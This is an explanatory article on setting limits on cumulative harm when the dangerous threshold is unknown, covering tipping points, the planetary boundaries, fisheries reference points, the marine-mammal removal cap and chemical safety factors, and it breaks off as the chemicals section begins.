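# Setting a limit on cumulative harm when the dangerous threshold is unknown

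## What it means to limit a total when the threshold is unknown

A cumulative limit caps the total amount of a harm or an activity, across all contributors and over time. Such limits matter when each contribution does little damage but the total can do a lot. For example, runoff from many farms can fill a lake with algae, and many boats with modest catches can cause a cod stock to collapse. Past a certain total, called the threshold or tipping point, such systems may shift abruptly, and often irreversibly, to a much worse state.

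*Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017), an economics paper on shared resources, notes that the exact location of a tipping point is almost always unknown. If people knew where the threshold lay, they would only have to argue about whether to stay below it. When they don't know, they still have to decide how far the total may rise, and ecologists, economists and game theorists disagree about how to make that decision.

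### The running total, the threshold and the limit

In one example, several users pump fresh groundwater from an aquifer close to salt water. If they draw the water table down too far, salt water enters and permanently spoils the aquifer. In Diekert's version, the users know roughly how much water there is, and rain or snowmelt refills the aquifer every year, but the geology is too complex for anyone to work out how much water must stay in the ground. Past pumping has done no harm, so the users know that their present level of use is safe, but they don't know whether any higher level would be.

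The quantity to add up depends on the system. Diekert adds up what all users take within one year, because the next year's rain replaces it. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, track the stock of water over many years, so their running total is extraction minus recharge. Pumping at or below the recharge rate adds no risk, and salt water can enter only when the stock falls below its lowest recorded level.

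The Greenland ice sheet, a larger and slower case, holds enough water to raise sea levels by about seven metres. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Below a critical height, this process leads to collapse even if global warming stops. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, place the threshold between 0.8 and 3.4°C of global warming.

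Temperature is only one possible control variable, the measurable quantity on which people set a limit. A team led by the climate scientist Dennis Höning related the threshold to cumulative carbon emissions. People have emitted about 500 gigatonnes so far, roughly halfway to the first tipping point, according to the American Geophysical Union's news item *The Greenland Ice Sheet is close to a melting point*. Other modellers use the volume of the ice. *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet*, from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, reports that once the ice falls below a critical value of 83 to 70% of its pre-industrial volume, further large losses become inevitable even if temperatures return to pre-industrial levels. Of these three variables, governments can directly cap only emissions, so a limit on warming or ice loss has to become a limit on carbon before it binds anyone.

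The threshold is a fact about the aquifer or the ice sheet, whereas the limit is a decision about how much risk to run. Two people who agree on all the science can still choose different limits, because one minds the risk more or gains more from the activity. Estimates of the threshold are about the fact, but they change as knowledge does, even if the threshold itself stays the same. The 2023 edition of the Global Tipping Points Report put the upper end of the range for Greenland's threshold at 3°C, and Abrams and colleagues raised it to 3.4°C in the next edition after new modelling. The same distinction underlies the planetary boundaries, a set of proposed limits for the whole Earth. An article on them in P2P Foundation's *Planetary Boundaries* treats abrupt change as a "hardwired feature of the Earth system" and the boundary as a judgment about how close to it people wish to go.

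The zone of uncertainty is the range of values in which the threshold may lie. The buffer is the distance people deliberately leave between the limit and the estimated threshold.

Treating the threshold as one fixed number is a simplification. Abrams and colleagues describe systems that tip at levels that might otherwise have been tolerable, because conditions change too fast or a random shock, such as a marine heatwave, pushes them over. *Hysteresis of the Greenland ice sheet from the Last Glacial Maximum* (Gutiérrez-González, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the final state of the ice sheet depends partly on how long the temperature stays above the critical value. A short excursion above that value might therefore do no lasting harm.

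### A threshold somewhere between 100 and 200

An artificial example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200 units. A total below 100 is safe and a total of 200 is certain disaster. In between, the chance that a total of S crosses the threshold is the share of the range that lies below S:

chance of crossing = (S − 100) / 100

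A total of 130 therefore carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, and each unit above 100 adds one percentage point. If thirty contributors each add one of those units, each raises the risk by only one point, but together they raise it to 30%.

The example also shows that a buffer may give little protection. A limit of 130 is 20 units below the central estimate of 150, yet it still fails three times in ten. The chance of failure falls to zero only when the limit is lowered to 100.

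Real ranges can look much like this one. Slides on climate negotiations from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2014) put the threshold for dangerous climate change between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If every value in that range were equally likely, a concentration of 400 would have a 25% chance of exceeding the threshold.

Now suppose that crossing the threshold would be obvious at once, and that the total has reached 150 with no sign of trouble. The threshold must then lie between 150 and 200, with each of those 50 units equally likely, so the chance that the next unit crosses it is 1 in 50. That chance was 1 in 100 for the first unit above 100, and it would be 1 in 10 if the total reached 190 without trouble. The chance that the next unit crosses the threshold, given that no earlier unit has, is called the hazard.

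Diekert gives the general rule. Let F(x) be the chance, judged at the outset, that the threshold lies at or below x. If the total has safely reached s, a further step of size d crosses the threshold with probability

[F(s + d) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

With s at 150 and d at 1, this comes to (0.51 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 2%. A clean record thus proves that the total reached so far is safe, but in this example it also makes the next step more dangerous than the last.

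Moving in small steps helps only if the system gives some early-warning signal, a measurable change that suggests the threshold is near. Without one, going from 100 to 150 in fifty steps of one unit carries the same overall chance of disaster, one half, as going there in a single step, because nobody learns from a safe step how near the threshold is. Diekert compares the problem to a balloon. Most people have seen enough balloons to know roughly what size is safe, but nobody can tell when the one in their hands will burst.

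### Known odds, unknown odds and hidden crossings

In the aquifer example, Diekert makes the generous assumptions that users know the odds and notice a crossing as soon as it happens. The users share one probability distribution for the threshold, which is reasonable if they have already learned all they can from similar aquifers, and the resource collapses as soon as they overstep. When the odds are known, anyone can calculate the risk of a given limit, even if people then disagree about whether to accept it.

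Often these odds are unknown. Under ambiguity, people may know the range of possible thresholds but not the probabilities within it. Without the assumption that every value from 100 to 200 is equally likely, we can't say that a total of 130 has a 30% chance of crossing the threshold. The chance is close to 100% if the threshold almost certainly lies near 110 and close to zero if it almost certainly lies near 190, and the range alone doesn't show which is right. Greenland is in this position, since treating every threshold from 0.8 to 3.4°C as equally likely would assume information that nobody has. Abrams and colleagues speak of "deep uncertainty" about tipping points in the Earth system, meaning that present knowledge does not permit precise probabilities. Their prototype risk register therefore sorts dangers by the temperature at which each system becomes vulnerable and leaves out likelihoods.

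Crossing the threshold may also go unnoticed for a time. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) distinguishes the moment a catastrophe is triggered from the moment it occurs, using the example of a skater heading out over thinning ice. The first crack is the trigger. The ice holds for a while longer, and the harm when it breaks depends on how far the skater is from shore by then. In the paper's model, the planner cannot observe the trigger and learns of the catastrophe only when it occurs.

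The Greenland ice sheet shows how long such a delay can be. Abrams and colleagues use an estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 years for its collapse. In Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2026), Martin Stendel and Ruth Mottram report that the ice sheet lost more ice than it gained for the thirtieth year in a row. But it would shrink whether it was adjusting to a warmer climate or had begun an unstoppable collapse, so we can't tell from the losses alone which is happening.

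The threshold estimates don't settle whether the threshold has been passed either. Current warming, about 1.3 to 1.4°C according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's release *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing*, is within the range that Abrams and colleagues give but below the 1.6 to 3.1°C that Gutiérrez-González and colleagues cite from earlier simulations. In November 2026, researchers from the University of Exeter and the British Antarctic Survey warned that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets may already have passed their tipping points, as Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *报告：极地部分冰盖或已越过气候临界点*. The evidence supports this only as a possibility.

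Liski and Salanié call the probability that past activity has already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has yet appeared, the legacy of the past. The running example gives a feel for it. Suppose the total jumps to 130 and stays there, and that a triggered catastrophe takes 50 years on average to appear, with the same chance of appearing in every year. Just after the jump the legacy is 30%. After t years without a catastrophe it is

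0.3e<sup>−t/50</sup> / (0.7 + 0.3e<sup>−t/50</sup>)

which comes to about 14% after 50 years. Quiet years are reassuring, then, but only in proportion to the delay. With an average delay of 1,000 years, closer to Greenland's pace, 50 quiet years bring the legacy down from 30% to just 29%. The ice sheet fits the formula only loosely, since it would melt away gradually instead of failing on one particular day, but a few decades of observation are short against its delay in either case.

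What a safe record shows also depends on how soon a crossing would be noticed. Someone who has just reached 150 without seeing a crossing, and who would see one at once, knows that the next unit has a 1 in 50 chance of crossing the threshold. If a crossing would show only much later, there is an even chance that they have already passed the threshold and a 1 in 100 chance that the next unit will cross it.

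### When many people share one total

So far, one party could have been responsible for the whole total, but usually many parties contribute and each decides for itself. Two simple games describe what can happen in that case.

In a prisoners' dilemma, each player gains by not contributing, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all contributed. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* gives an example with two countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 4. If one country cuts, both receive a benefit of 3, and if both cut, each receives 5. If the other country cuts, a country gets 1 by cutting and 3 by not cutting. If the other does not cut, it gets −1 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. Neither country therefore cuts, and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both cut.

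In a coordination game, each player wants to contribute if the others do, so a good and a bad outcome can both be stable. A known threshold can create such a game. Suppose cutting still costs a country 4 and joint action still brings it 5, but the total stays below the threshold only if both countries cut. A country that expects the other to cut then prefers to cut too, because it gains 1 instead of 0. If it expects the other to hold back, it also holds back, because it would lose 4 by cutting alone. Diekert finds the same two outcomes for an aquifer with a known threshold, if the amount that users can safely share is large enough to be worth protecting.

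| What countries A and B do | Prisoners' dilemma (payoff to A, payoff to B) | Coordination game (payoff to A, payoff to B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cut | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only A cuts | −1, 3 | −4, 0 |
| Only B cuts | 3, −1 | 0, −4 |
| Neither cuts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

### The rival answers

One school would set the limit at the safe end of the zone of uncertainty, which is 100 in the running example. In resource economics, the safe minimum standard puts a floor under the resource, such as a lowest permitted water level, and keeps it unless the cost to society is intolerable. Economists who weigh benefit against risk would let the total rise until the gain from one more unit no longer exceeds the hazard multiplied by the loss, which may happen well above 100. Agreeing on a number may not be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that uncertainty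 about the threshold's location turns the coordination game back into a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by breaking the limit.

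## Planetary boundaries and the rule of stopping at the safe end of the range

The best-known limits set at the safe end of the range are the planetary boundaries. In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) identified nine processes that help keep the Earth in a state people can live in, including the climate, the ozone layer and the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus. They proposed numerical limits for seven of the nine. Where they could only estimate a range for the dangerous threshold, they aimed to set the limit at the lower end. Researchers revised the framework in 2015 and 2023, and since 2024 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) has published a yearly report on how the planet compares with these limits.

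### The case for stopping early

The argument starts from the Holocene, the stable period of roughly 12,000 years since the last ice age, during which farming, cities and every complex society developed. Rockström and colleagues point out that people have built their economies and institutions around Holocene conditions and now depend on them. They therefore take the range in which each process varied during the Holocene as the reference for a desirable planet. They think those conditions might last for thousands more years without human pressure. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* proposes a more modest aim, a stable state that is warmer than the Holocene but, with luck, still safe.

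Governments cannot renegotiate the point at which an ice sheet collapses as they can a budget or a treaty, however expensive it is to stay below it. They may not see such a point coming either. Rockström and colleagues give the example of the ozone hole, which took scientists by surprise. Chlorofluorocarbons and similar gases built up in the air until, in the cold of the Antarctic spring, the ozone in the lower stratosphere effectively disappeared. On this view, if crossing a threshold could threaten a liveable Earth, may be irreversible and is likely to happen without warning, people should stop at the lowest point where the threshold might lie. Below that point, societies can develop however they choose.

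The processes also affect one another. In one simulation that Rockström and colleagues describe, clearing the forest of the northern Amazon shifts the jet stream and changes temperature and rainfall in Tibet, near the glaciers that supply water to about 500 million people. They call the clearing extreme, and they had not analysed the interactions between boundaries. But they concluded from examples like this one that many of these interactions would shrink the safe operating space. Each boundary applies only if no other has been crossed, so the true safe level may be lower than the published one.

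The rule also has the practical advantage of needing no probabilities, which is useful under ambiguity, when nobody knows the odds within the range. But the limit stays the same even when people do know something about the odds. In the running example, it is 100 whether the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200 or almost certainly lies near 190.

### From a process to a number

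The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a process that matters for the state of the whole Earth.
2. Choose a control variable that captures the process and that scientists can measure.
3. Estimate the zone of uncertainty, using evidence such as climate records, computer models and the range of variation in the Holocene.
4. Set the boundary at the lower end of the zone.
5. Report the present value, so that everyone can see which side of the boundary it is on.

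For climate change, Rockström and colleagues chose the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and radiative forcing as the two control variables. Radiative forcing is the change that human activity has made to the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre.

The zone for carbon dioxide comes from the geological record. Over the past 65 million years, the planet cooled as carbon dioxide fell, but it stayed largely free of ice until the concentration reached about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. If large ice sheets formed somewhere between 550 and 350 ppm as the concentration fell, they might disappear somewhere in the same range as it rises. The boundary is therefore at the safe end of that range, 350 ppm. The concentration had passed that level in 1987, according to *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026). When the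 team proposed the boundary in 2009, the air already held about 387 ppm, so meeting it required lowering the concentration, not just stopping the rise.

The inference from freezing to melting is uncertain because an established ice sheet can survive in conditions too warm for a new one to form. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how large this effect is, but they had other reasons for caution. Climate models of the time estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, but they included only fast responses, such as changes in cloud and sea ice. Adding slow responses, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation, raised the estimate to about 6°C. Arctic sea ice and mountain glaciers were also already retreating with carbon dioxide at 387 ppm.

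In *Planetary Health Check 2025*, Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025) have since lowered the upper end of the zone from 550 to 450 ppm and left the boundary at 350. If every value in the zone is equally likely to be the threshold, as in the running example, the present concentration of 426 ppm has a 38% chance of being past the threshold under the old range and a 76% chance under the new one. The scientists assign no such probabilities, and the upper end now marks high risk, not certain disaster. Still, looking only at the lower end has a weakness, because the estimated danger can double while the boundary stays the same.

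The choice of control variable can matter as much as the choice of buffer. For radiative forcing, the boundary is 1 watt per square metre and the zone of uncertainty ends at 1.5. In 2009 the carbon dioxide and forcing boundaries were roughly equivalent, because the cooling effect of airborne particles cancelled out the warming effect of the other greenhouse gases. Rockström and colleagues warned that this balance could change. Forcing is now 3.1 watts per square metre, about twice the upper end of its zone, while carbon dioxide is still within its zone.

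Biodiversity loss is a harder case, because no one has identified a global threshold for it. Rockström and colleagues included it because a variety of species helps ecosystems withstand shocks, so losing species could make other thresholds easier to cross. They found no good measure of that role and used the extinction rate as a stopgap. In the fossil record, between 0.1 and 1 species per million goes extinct each year. They set the boundary at 10 per million, ten times the top of that range, and the upper end of the zone of uncertainty at 100. With eight million plant and animal species, a common estimate, the boundary allows 80 extinctions a year.

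These two numbers are powers of ten above a natural rate. They reflect how far above that rate the team was willing to go, not an estimate of where an ecosystem would fail. The count also treats all species alike, although the team noted that losing a top predator or a reef-building coral does far more damage than losing most other species. Biermann and Kim (2020), in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, recount that the 2015 revision widened the boundary to "biosphere integrity" and still described its measures as interim. One measure now in use is the share of plant growth that people take, with a boundary of 10%.

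### Seven of nine crossed

PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), the latest edition of the annual report, reports that seven of the nine boundaries have been crossed. The table compares the 2026 readings in Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026) with the boundaries and high-risk lines that Sakschewski and colleagues used in 2025. *A Living Planet* is an online presentation by the studio that draws the report's figures.

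| Process | Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | 350 | 450 | 426 |
| | Radiative forcing (watts per square metre) | 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| | Share of plant growth taken by people | 10% | 20% | 21% |
| Land use | Share of original forest remaining | 75% | 54% | 64% |
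| Freshwater | Share of land with disturbed streamflow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| | Share of land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 50% | 22% |
| Nutrient flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| | Mined phosphorus put on cropland (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation (lower is more acidic) | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.85 |
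| Novel entities | Share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | none set | crossed |
| Airborne particles | Difference in haze between the hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Ozone layer | Average ozone (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 286 |

*Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) places climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities in the high-risk zone, and land use, freshwater and ocean acidification in the zone of increasing risk. *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026) reports that all seven are at their worst recorded levels, while the ozone layer and airborne particles have improved over the past decade.

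The number of boundaries crossed has risen from three in 2009 to four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025. Part of that rise reflects growing pressure on the planet, and part comes from changes in how the boundaries are measured. In 2009 the freshwater boundary was 4,000 cubic kilometres of water consumed a year, and people consumed about 2,600. Scientists now measure the share of land with disturbed rivers or soils, and on that measure the boundary is crossed. The 2009 team had no number for chemical pollution.

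Ocean acidification shows how small the margin can be. Its control variable describes how easily corals and shellfish can build their shells from aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate. The 2009 boundary was 2.75, or 80% of a pre-industrial value of 3.44, and the present reading of 2.85 would be on the safe side of it. Sakschewski and colleagues moved the boundary to 2.86 and reported the first crossing after updating their data and methods. Acidification is continuing, but its status as the seventh planetary boundary to be crossed depended on the revised value.

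Readings can change for the same reason. The figure for remaining forest rose from 59% in the 2025 edition to 64% in 2026, and the share of plant growth taken by people fell from 30% to 21%. Forests can't have regrown that much in a year, and the land boundary is among the seven at their worst recorded levels, so new data or methods must account for most of the change. Comparing editions is therefore a poor way to track the planet's condition unless someone has recalculated the earlier years.

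### What a crossed boundary implies

A crossed boundary means that the control variable has entered the zone where a threshold may lie. For a process without a known threshold, it means only that the variable has passed the level that experts judged safe. It does not show that the Earth has tipped in either case. Biermann and Kim note that the 2015 revision made this explicit after critics had confused boundaries with tipping points. Whether some of the thresholds exist is a separate dispute. According to Thompson, Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 revision, compared a crossed boundary to high blood pressure, which does not guarantee a heart attack but raises the risk of one.

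People can also bring a control variable back. After governments agreed to phase out ozone-depleting gases under the Montreal Protocol, the concentration of those gases in the lower atmosphere fell by 8 to 9% from its peak by 2005, and the ozone layer outside the polar regions has stayed within its boundary. Globaïa takes this as proof that a crossed boundary "is not a door locked behind us" and adds that none of the present breaches is permanent yet. No one can know that, because if carbon dioxide has already pushed an ice sheet past its threshold, the ice may keep melting even if the concentration comes down again.

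Rockström and colleagues also could not say how long a boundary could safely be exceeded. They expected humanity to keep its freedom to develop provided it did not exceed the boundaries "for too long". Atmospheric carbon dioxide has now been above the 350 ppm boundary for almost forty years.

### Hidden values

Choosing the safe end of the range is a decision about risk, and Biermann and Kim object that scientists made it on everyone's behalf. Rockström and colleagues admitted that a safe distance depends on "normative judgments of how societies choose to deal with risk and uncertainty", but Biermann and Kim argue that this did not change how the group worked. Almost all 29 authors were natural scientists, and they did not systematically seek the views of governments or civil society, although the boundaries could have profound consequences for both. Where they were unsure, they took the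 lower value, which amounts to a strict reading of the precautionary principle.

The 2009 paper gives this objection a good deal of support. The team called its ocean acidification boundary a "subjective value" and its nitrogen boundary "a first guess only", and it did not strictly follow its own rule for phosphorus. Phosphorus washed into the sea can starve deep water of oxygen, and modelling suggests that an inflow just 20% above the natural rate may have been enough to set off mass die-offs in the distant past. The team nonetheless set the boundary at about ten times the natural rate. It reasoned that such an event would take more than a thousand years to develop, and that known reserves of phosphate rock would run out before a complete one occurred. This may well be sensible, but it depends on a judgment about how much the distant future should count, which can't be made from geochemistry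 alone.

One reply from defenders of the framework is that the scientists published the whole zone as well as the boundary, so anyone who would accept more risk can pick a higher number. Another, in the 2015 revision, is that the framework "does not dictate how societies should develop" and leaves such choices, including questions of fairness, to politics. Later work makes some of the values explicit. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023) sets one group of limits to keep the Earth stable and another to keep people from significant harm, then adopts whichever is stricter. For climate and airborne particles, the limits that protect people were stricter.

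These replies work better for some boundaries than for others. For carbon dioxide, a reader can see the evidence for the zone and disagree only about where in it to stop. For extinctions, the ends of the zone are themselves judgements, so publishing both doesn't separate the facts from the values. Adding limits for justice doesn't settle who gets to choose, either. The German Advisory Council on Global Change was plainer about this in the 1990s, when it developed "guard rails", a forerunner of the planetary boundaries. Biermann and Kim report that the council described its guard rails as a normative decision about which risks are intolerable.

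Biermann and Kim also cite scientists who thought some of the 2009 limits were too generous. *Nature*, which published a shorter version of the proposal, ran an editorial warning that governments might use the boundaries to excuse damage up to the limits.

### The cost of compliance

The rule of stopping at the safe end doesn't account for what people give up by stopping there, which an economist would want to know. In the running example, the limit is 100 whether the units between 100 and 130 feed a city or make almost no difference to anyone.

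*A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries* (Sureth, Kalkuhl and colleagues, 2023), which Rockström co-authored, addresses this problem and criticizes both of the usual economic methods. Cost-effectiveness analysis takes a limit as given and looks for the cheapest way to meet it. It leaves out the damage that the limit prevents, so the policy looks like pure expense, and it can't show whether a stricter limit would be better. Cost-benefit analysis calculates the best level by weighing gains against damage. In theory, it could include every threshold and uncertainty.

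In practice, they argue, analysts can count only what they can estimate, so they leave out poorly understood thresholds and catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. They also leave out unexpected good outcomes, but people generally mind a catastrophe more than they would welcome a windfall of the same size, so the omissions lead to too much damaging activity. Short time horizons make this worse. Such studies, they write, never follow the effects of climate tipping points beyond 2100, whereas the melting of Greenland and West Antarctica would take centuries to raise sea level by roughly ten metres.

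Sureth and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. Their model follows a stock of pollution, Z, to which people add an amount X each year and from which nature removes a share δ:

change in Z = X − δ(Z) × Z

The share depends on Z because a strained system recovers more slowly. Land and oceans have so far absorbed 56% of the carbon dioxide people have emitted, but they absorb it less effectively as they become saturated. Society benefits from the activity that causes the pollution, though each extra unit brings less benefit than the last. The growing stock of pollution also harms society. The planner chooses the path that gives the greatest benefit after subtracting damage, while always keeping the stock within a fixed limit.

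Suppose that limit is 100. If ordinary damage outweighs the benefit of further pollution at 80, the planner stops at 80. If the benefit would outweigh the damage that analysts can measure all the way to 160, the planner stops at 100, because the limit guards against the damage they can't measure. The planner can also choose when to pollute within the limit. Sureth and colleagues cite a study of the 2°C climate target which found that counting damage along the way justified deeper early cuts in emissions and a higher carbon price.

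This is a good answer to the complaint that fixed limits are incompatible with economics, but it only partly meets the objection about cost. The model takes the limit as given, so weighing costs and benefits can persuade the planner to stop before the limit but never to exceed it. Someone who thinks 100 is too strict will want to know the benefit of stopping there. In the running example, the first unit above 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the catastrophe, so stopping at 100 makes economic sense only if the catastrophe would cost at least a hundred times as much as that unit is worth.

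That is easy to believe for the loss of the polar ice sheets, but much harder for nitrogen. People fix nitrogen mainly to grow food, and going from the present 165 million tonnes a year to the boundary of 62 million would be a cut of more than 60%. Rockström and colleagues knew of no global threshold for nitrogen that such a cut would avoid. They valued the cut for keeping lakes, coasts and soils resilient, and anyone arguing for one that large has to show how much resilience it would preserve and how people would still grow enough to eat.

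## How large a safety buffer should be in fisheries, chemicals and carbon budgets

Regulators who manage fish stocks, marine mammals and chemicals in food have spent decades developing formulas for staying well short of a dangerous threshold. The formulas differ mainly in what determines the size of the buffer. In fisheries, the buffer grows with measurement error. For chemicals it is a fixed factor, and for carbon it depends on an explicitly chosen probability.

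### Fish stocks and measurement error

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments around the Northeast Atlantic on how much fish their fleets can catch. For each well-studied stock, it estimates B<sub>lim</sub>, the weight of spawning fish below which there is a high risk that too few young fish will join the stock. This minimum works like a cap on cumulative harm, because the stock moves closer to it as the fleets' combined catch grows.

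Nobody can count the fish directly, so a stock that seems to be just above B<sub>lim</sub> may really be below it. ICES therefore uses a second, higher level, the precautionary reference point B<sub>pa</sub>:

B<sub>pa</sub> = B<sub>lim</sub> × exp(1.645 × σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the stock estimate. A σ of 0.2 means the estimate is typically off by roughly 20%. The formula uses 1.645 because 5% of values in a normal distribution lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. If the estimated stock equals B<sub>pa</sub>, there is about a 5% chance that the true stock is below B<sub>lim</sub>. Arni Magnusson, who documented the formula for ICES's software, explains that managers can compare a stock with B<sub>pa</sub> to see whether they can be at least 95% sure that it is above B<sub>lim</sub>.

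For blue whiting, a small relative of cod, ICES's *Blue whiting (Micromesistius poutassou) in subareas 1–9, 12, and 14* (2021) gives a B<sub>lim</sub> of 1.5 million tonnes and a σ of 0.246. The multiplier is exp(1.645 × 0.246), or 1.5, so B<sub>pa</sub> is 2.25 million tonnes. A σ of 0.1 would give a B<sub>pa</sub> of 1.77 million tonnes, and a σ of 0.4 would give 2.90 million. When scientists have no estimate of σ, or one that looks unrealistically low, they often use a multiplier of 1.4, according to a workshop report by ICES (2022).

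B<sub>pa</sub> is usually also the trigger below which ICES advises fishing less. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) allows fishing at the full sustainable rate while the stock is above this trigger and lowers the rate in proportion as the stock falls below it, so ICES advises fishing a stock at 80% of its trigger at 80% of the full rate. If no reduction would bring the stock back above B<sub>lim</sub> within the forecast period, ICES advises catching nothing. Governments can agree on their own plan, which ICES follows if it finds the plan precautionary. The plan for blue whiting cuts the fishing rate more steeply than the general rule, to about a sixth of the full rate at B<sub>lim</sub>.

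The formula allows for error in the stock estimate but not for fleets that ignore the advice. In 2021, ICES advised a blue whiting catch of at most 929,000 tonnes, and fleets took an estimated 1.24 million, a third more. ICES warned that the agreed plan might no longer be precautionary if this continued, because it had tested the plan without allowing for regular overshoots. In its advice for 2026, ICES still used the same B<sub>lim</sub> and B<sub>pa</sub>, and expected the 2025 catch to be 21% above what it had advised. Blue whiting is still well above B<sub>pa</sub>, but Norway's Institute of Marine Research (2025) reports that Northeast Arctic cod lies between B<sub>lim</sub> and B<sub>pa</sub>, and that governments still set its 2025 quota above the scientific advice.

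### The search for B<sub>lim</sub>

A deeper objection is that the formula requires a value for B<sub>lim</sub>, the stock size below which the supply of young fish begins to fail. To estimate it, scientists need records from years when the stock was that small, so the best evidence comes from stocks that people have already overfished.

For many stocks this evidence is missing or unclear. The ICES workshop reported that scientists had set B<sub>lim</sub> at the smallest recorded stock size for 32 of 79 stocks, and had derived it from that size for 10 more. The blue whiting value is also approximately the smallest size on record, as is the 4,200 tonnes that ICES's *Cod in divisions 7.e–k* (2025) gives for cod in the western English Channel and southern Celtic Seas. This choice is cautious for a stock that has never been small, because the real danger point may be much lower. But if a stock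 has been depleted since records began, its smallest recorded size may already be below the danger point, and the workshop warned that using it as B<sub>lim</sub> could then encourage further depletion.

Better records don't always make the threshold clear. For herring west of Scotland, three methods of estimating B<sub>lim</sub> gave about 47,000, 107,000 and 431,000 tonnes. The highest is about nine times the lowest, and a multiplier of 1.4 gives little protection against an error of that size.

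One alternative is to set B<sub>lim</sub> at a share of the stock that would exist without fishing, such as 10 to 25%. This can be done without having seen the stock collapse, but people have fished European waters for so long that it is hard to estimate how many cod an unfished North Sea would hold. The workshop also found no correlation between levels set as a share of the largest stock on record and the levels at which the supply of young fish actually fell. It left the guidelines for such stocks unchanged.

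Some stocks may have a threshold in the stricter sense used here. In a stock with an Allee effect, each remaining fish contributes less to the stock's growth once numbers fall far enough, so the stock may fail to recover even after fishing stops. The workshop describes an analysis of cod off southern Newfoundland that found this effect below about 45% of the largest stock on record. In *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points*, Jacobsen, Aristegui-Ezquibela and colleagues describe a later ICES workshop, which recommended that ICES keep B<sub>lim</sub> above any such level that scientists can estimate and stop using the smallest recorded stock as B<sub>lim</sub>.

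ICES (2025) reports that a growing number of stocks in the Celtic Seas are below B<sub>lim</sub>, although fishing pressure has fallen over the past decade. Many of these stocks have produced few young fish in recent years. A buffer against measurement error can't prevent a decline that has other causes, though it can prompt managers to cut catches sooner.

### Marine mammals and a deliberately low count

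The United States has a rule for whales, dolphins and seals that doesn't require anyone to locate a danger point. In 1994, Congress capped the number of animals that people may kill each year from each population, and called the cap the "potential biological removal" (PBR). Taylor, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *Suggested Guidelines for Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals*, give the formula:

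PBR = N<sub>min</sub> × ½R<sub>max</sub> × F<sub>r</sub>

N<sub>min</sub> is a deliberately low estimate of the population, normally one with an 80% chance of being below the true number. R<sub>max</sub> is the population's maximum growth rate, which defaults to 4% a year for whales and dolphins and 12% for seals. Halving R<sub>max</sub> leaves part of the growth for recovery. F<sub>r</sub> is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1, with a default of 0.1 for endangered species.

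Suppose a survey puts a dolphin population at 10,000, with a σ of 0.3. The low estimate is 10,000 / exp(0.842 × 0.3), or about 7,770. With a growth rate of 4% and a recovery factor of 0.5, the cap is 7,770 × 0.02 × 0.5, or about 78 deaths a year. A less precise survey, with a σ of 0.6, would lower the cap to 60. If the species were endangered, the cap would be about 16 even with a σ of 0.3.

This limit applies to the total harm from all contributors, so a fishery that kills only a few dolphins can still be part of a total that exceeds it. NOAA Fisheries, the US agency that applies the rule, lists accidental capture in fishing gear, ship strikes, military sonar, entanglement in debris, research and subsistence hunting among the causes that can count towards the limit.

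The biologists who developed the rule used simulated populations to look for settings that would keep at least 95% of healthy populations healthy for 20 years and let at least 95% of depleted ones recover within a century. Using the low population estimate met both goals when the data were unbiased, and a recovery factor of 0.5 was enough to meet them under plausible biases. This answers most of the objection about failed stocks, since a simulated collapse harms no real population. But the test depends on the accuracy of the population model. A real population grows at its maximum rate only when it is well below the number its habitat can support, so measuring that rate directly, instead of using the default, requires a depleted population.

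The rule is also harder to apply to harm that doesn't kill. Williams (2016) used PBR as a stand-in limit for pressures that leave marine animals with less prey. He notes that including every source of uncertainty can produce predicted effects that range from negligible to catastrophic. With a range that wide, a formula that adds caution for each uncertainty may allow no activity at all.

### Chemicals and the factor of 100

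Toxicologists usually start with the highest dose at which test animals showed no harm and divide it by a fixed number:

acceptable daily dose = highest dose with no observed harm / (10 × 10)

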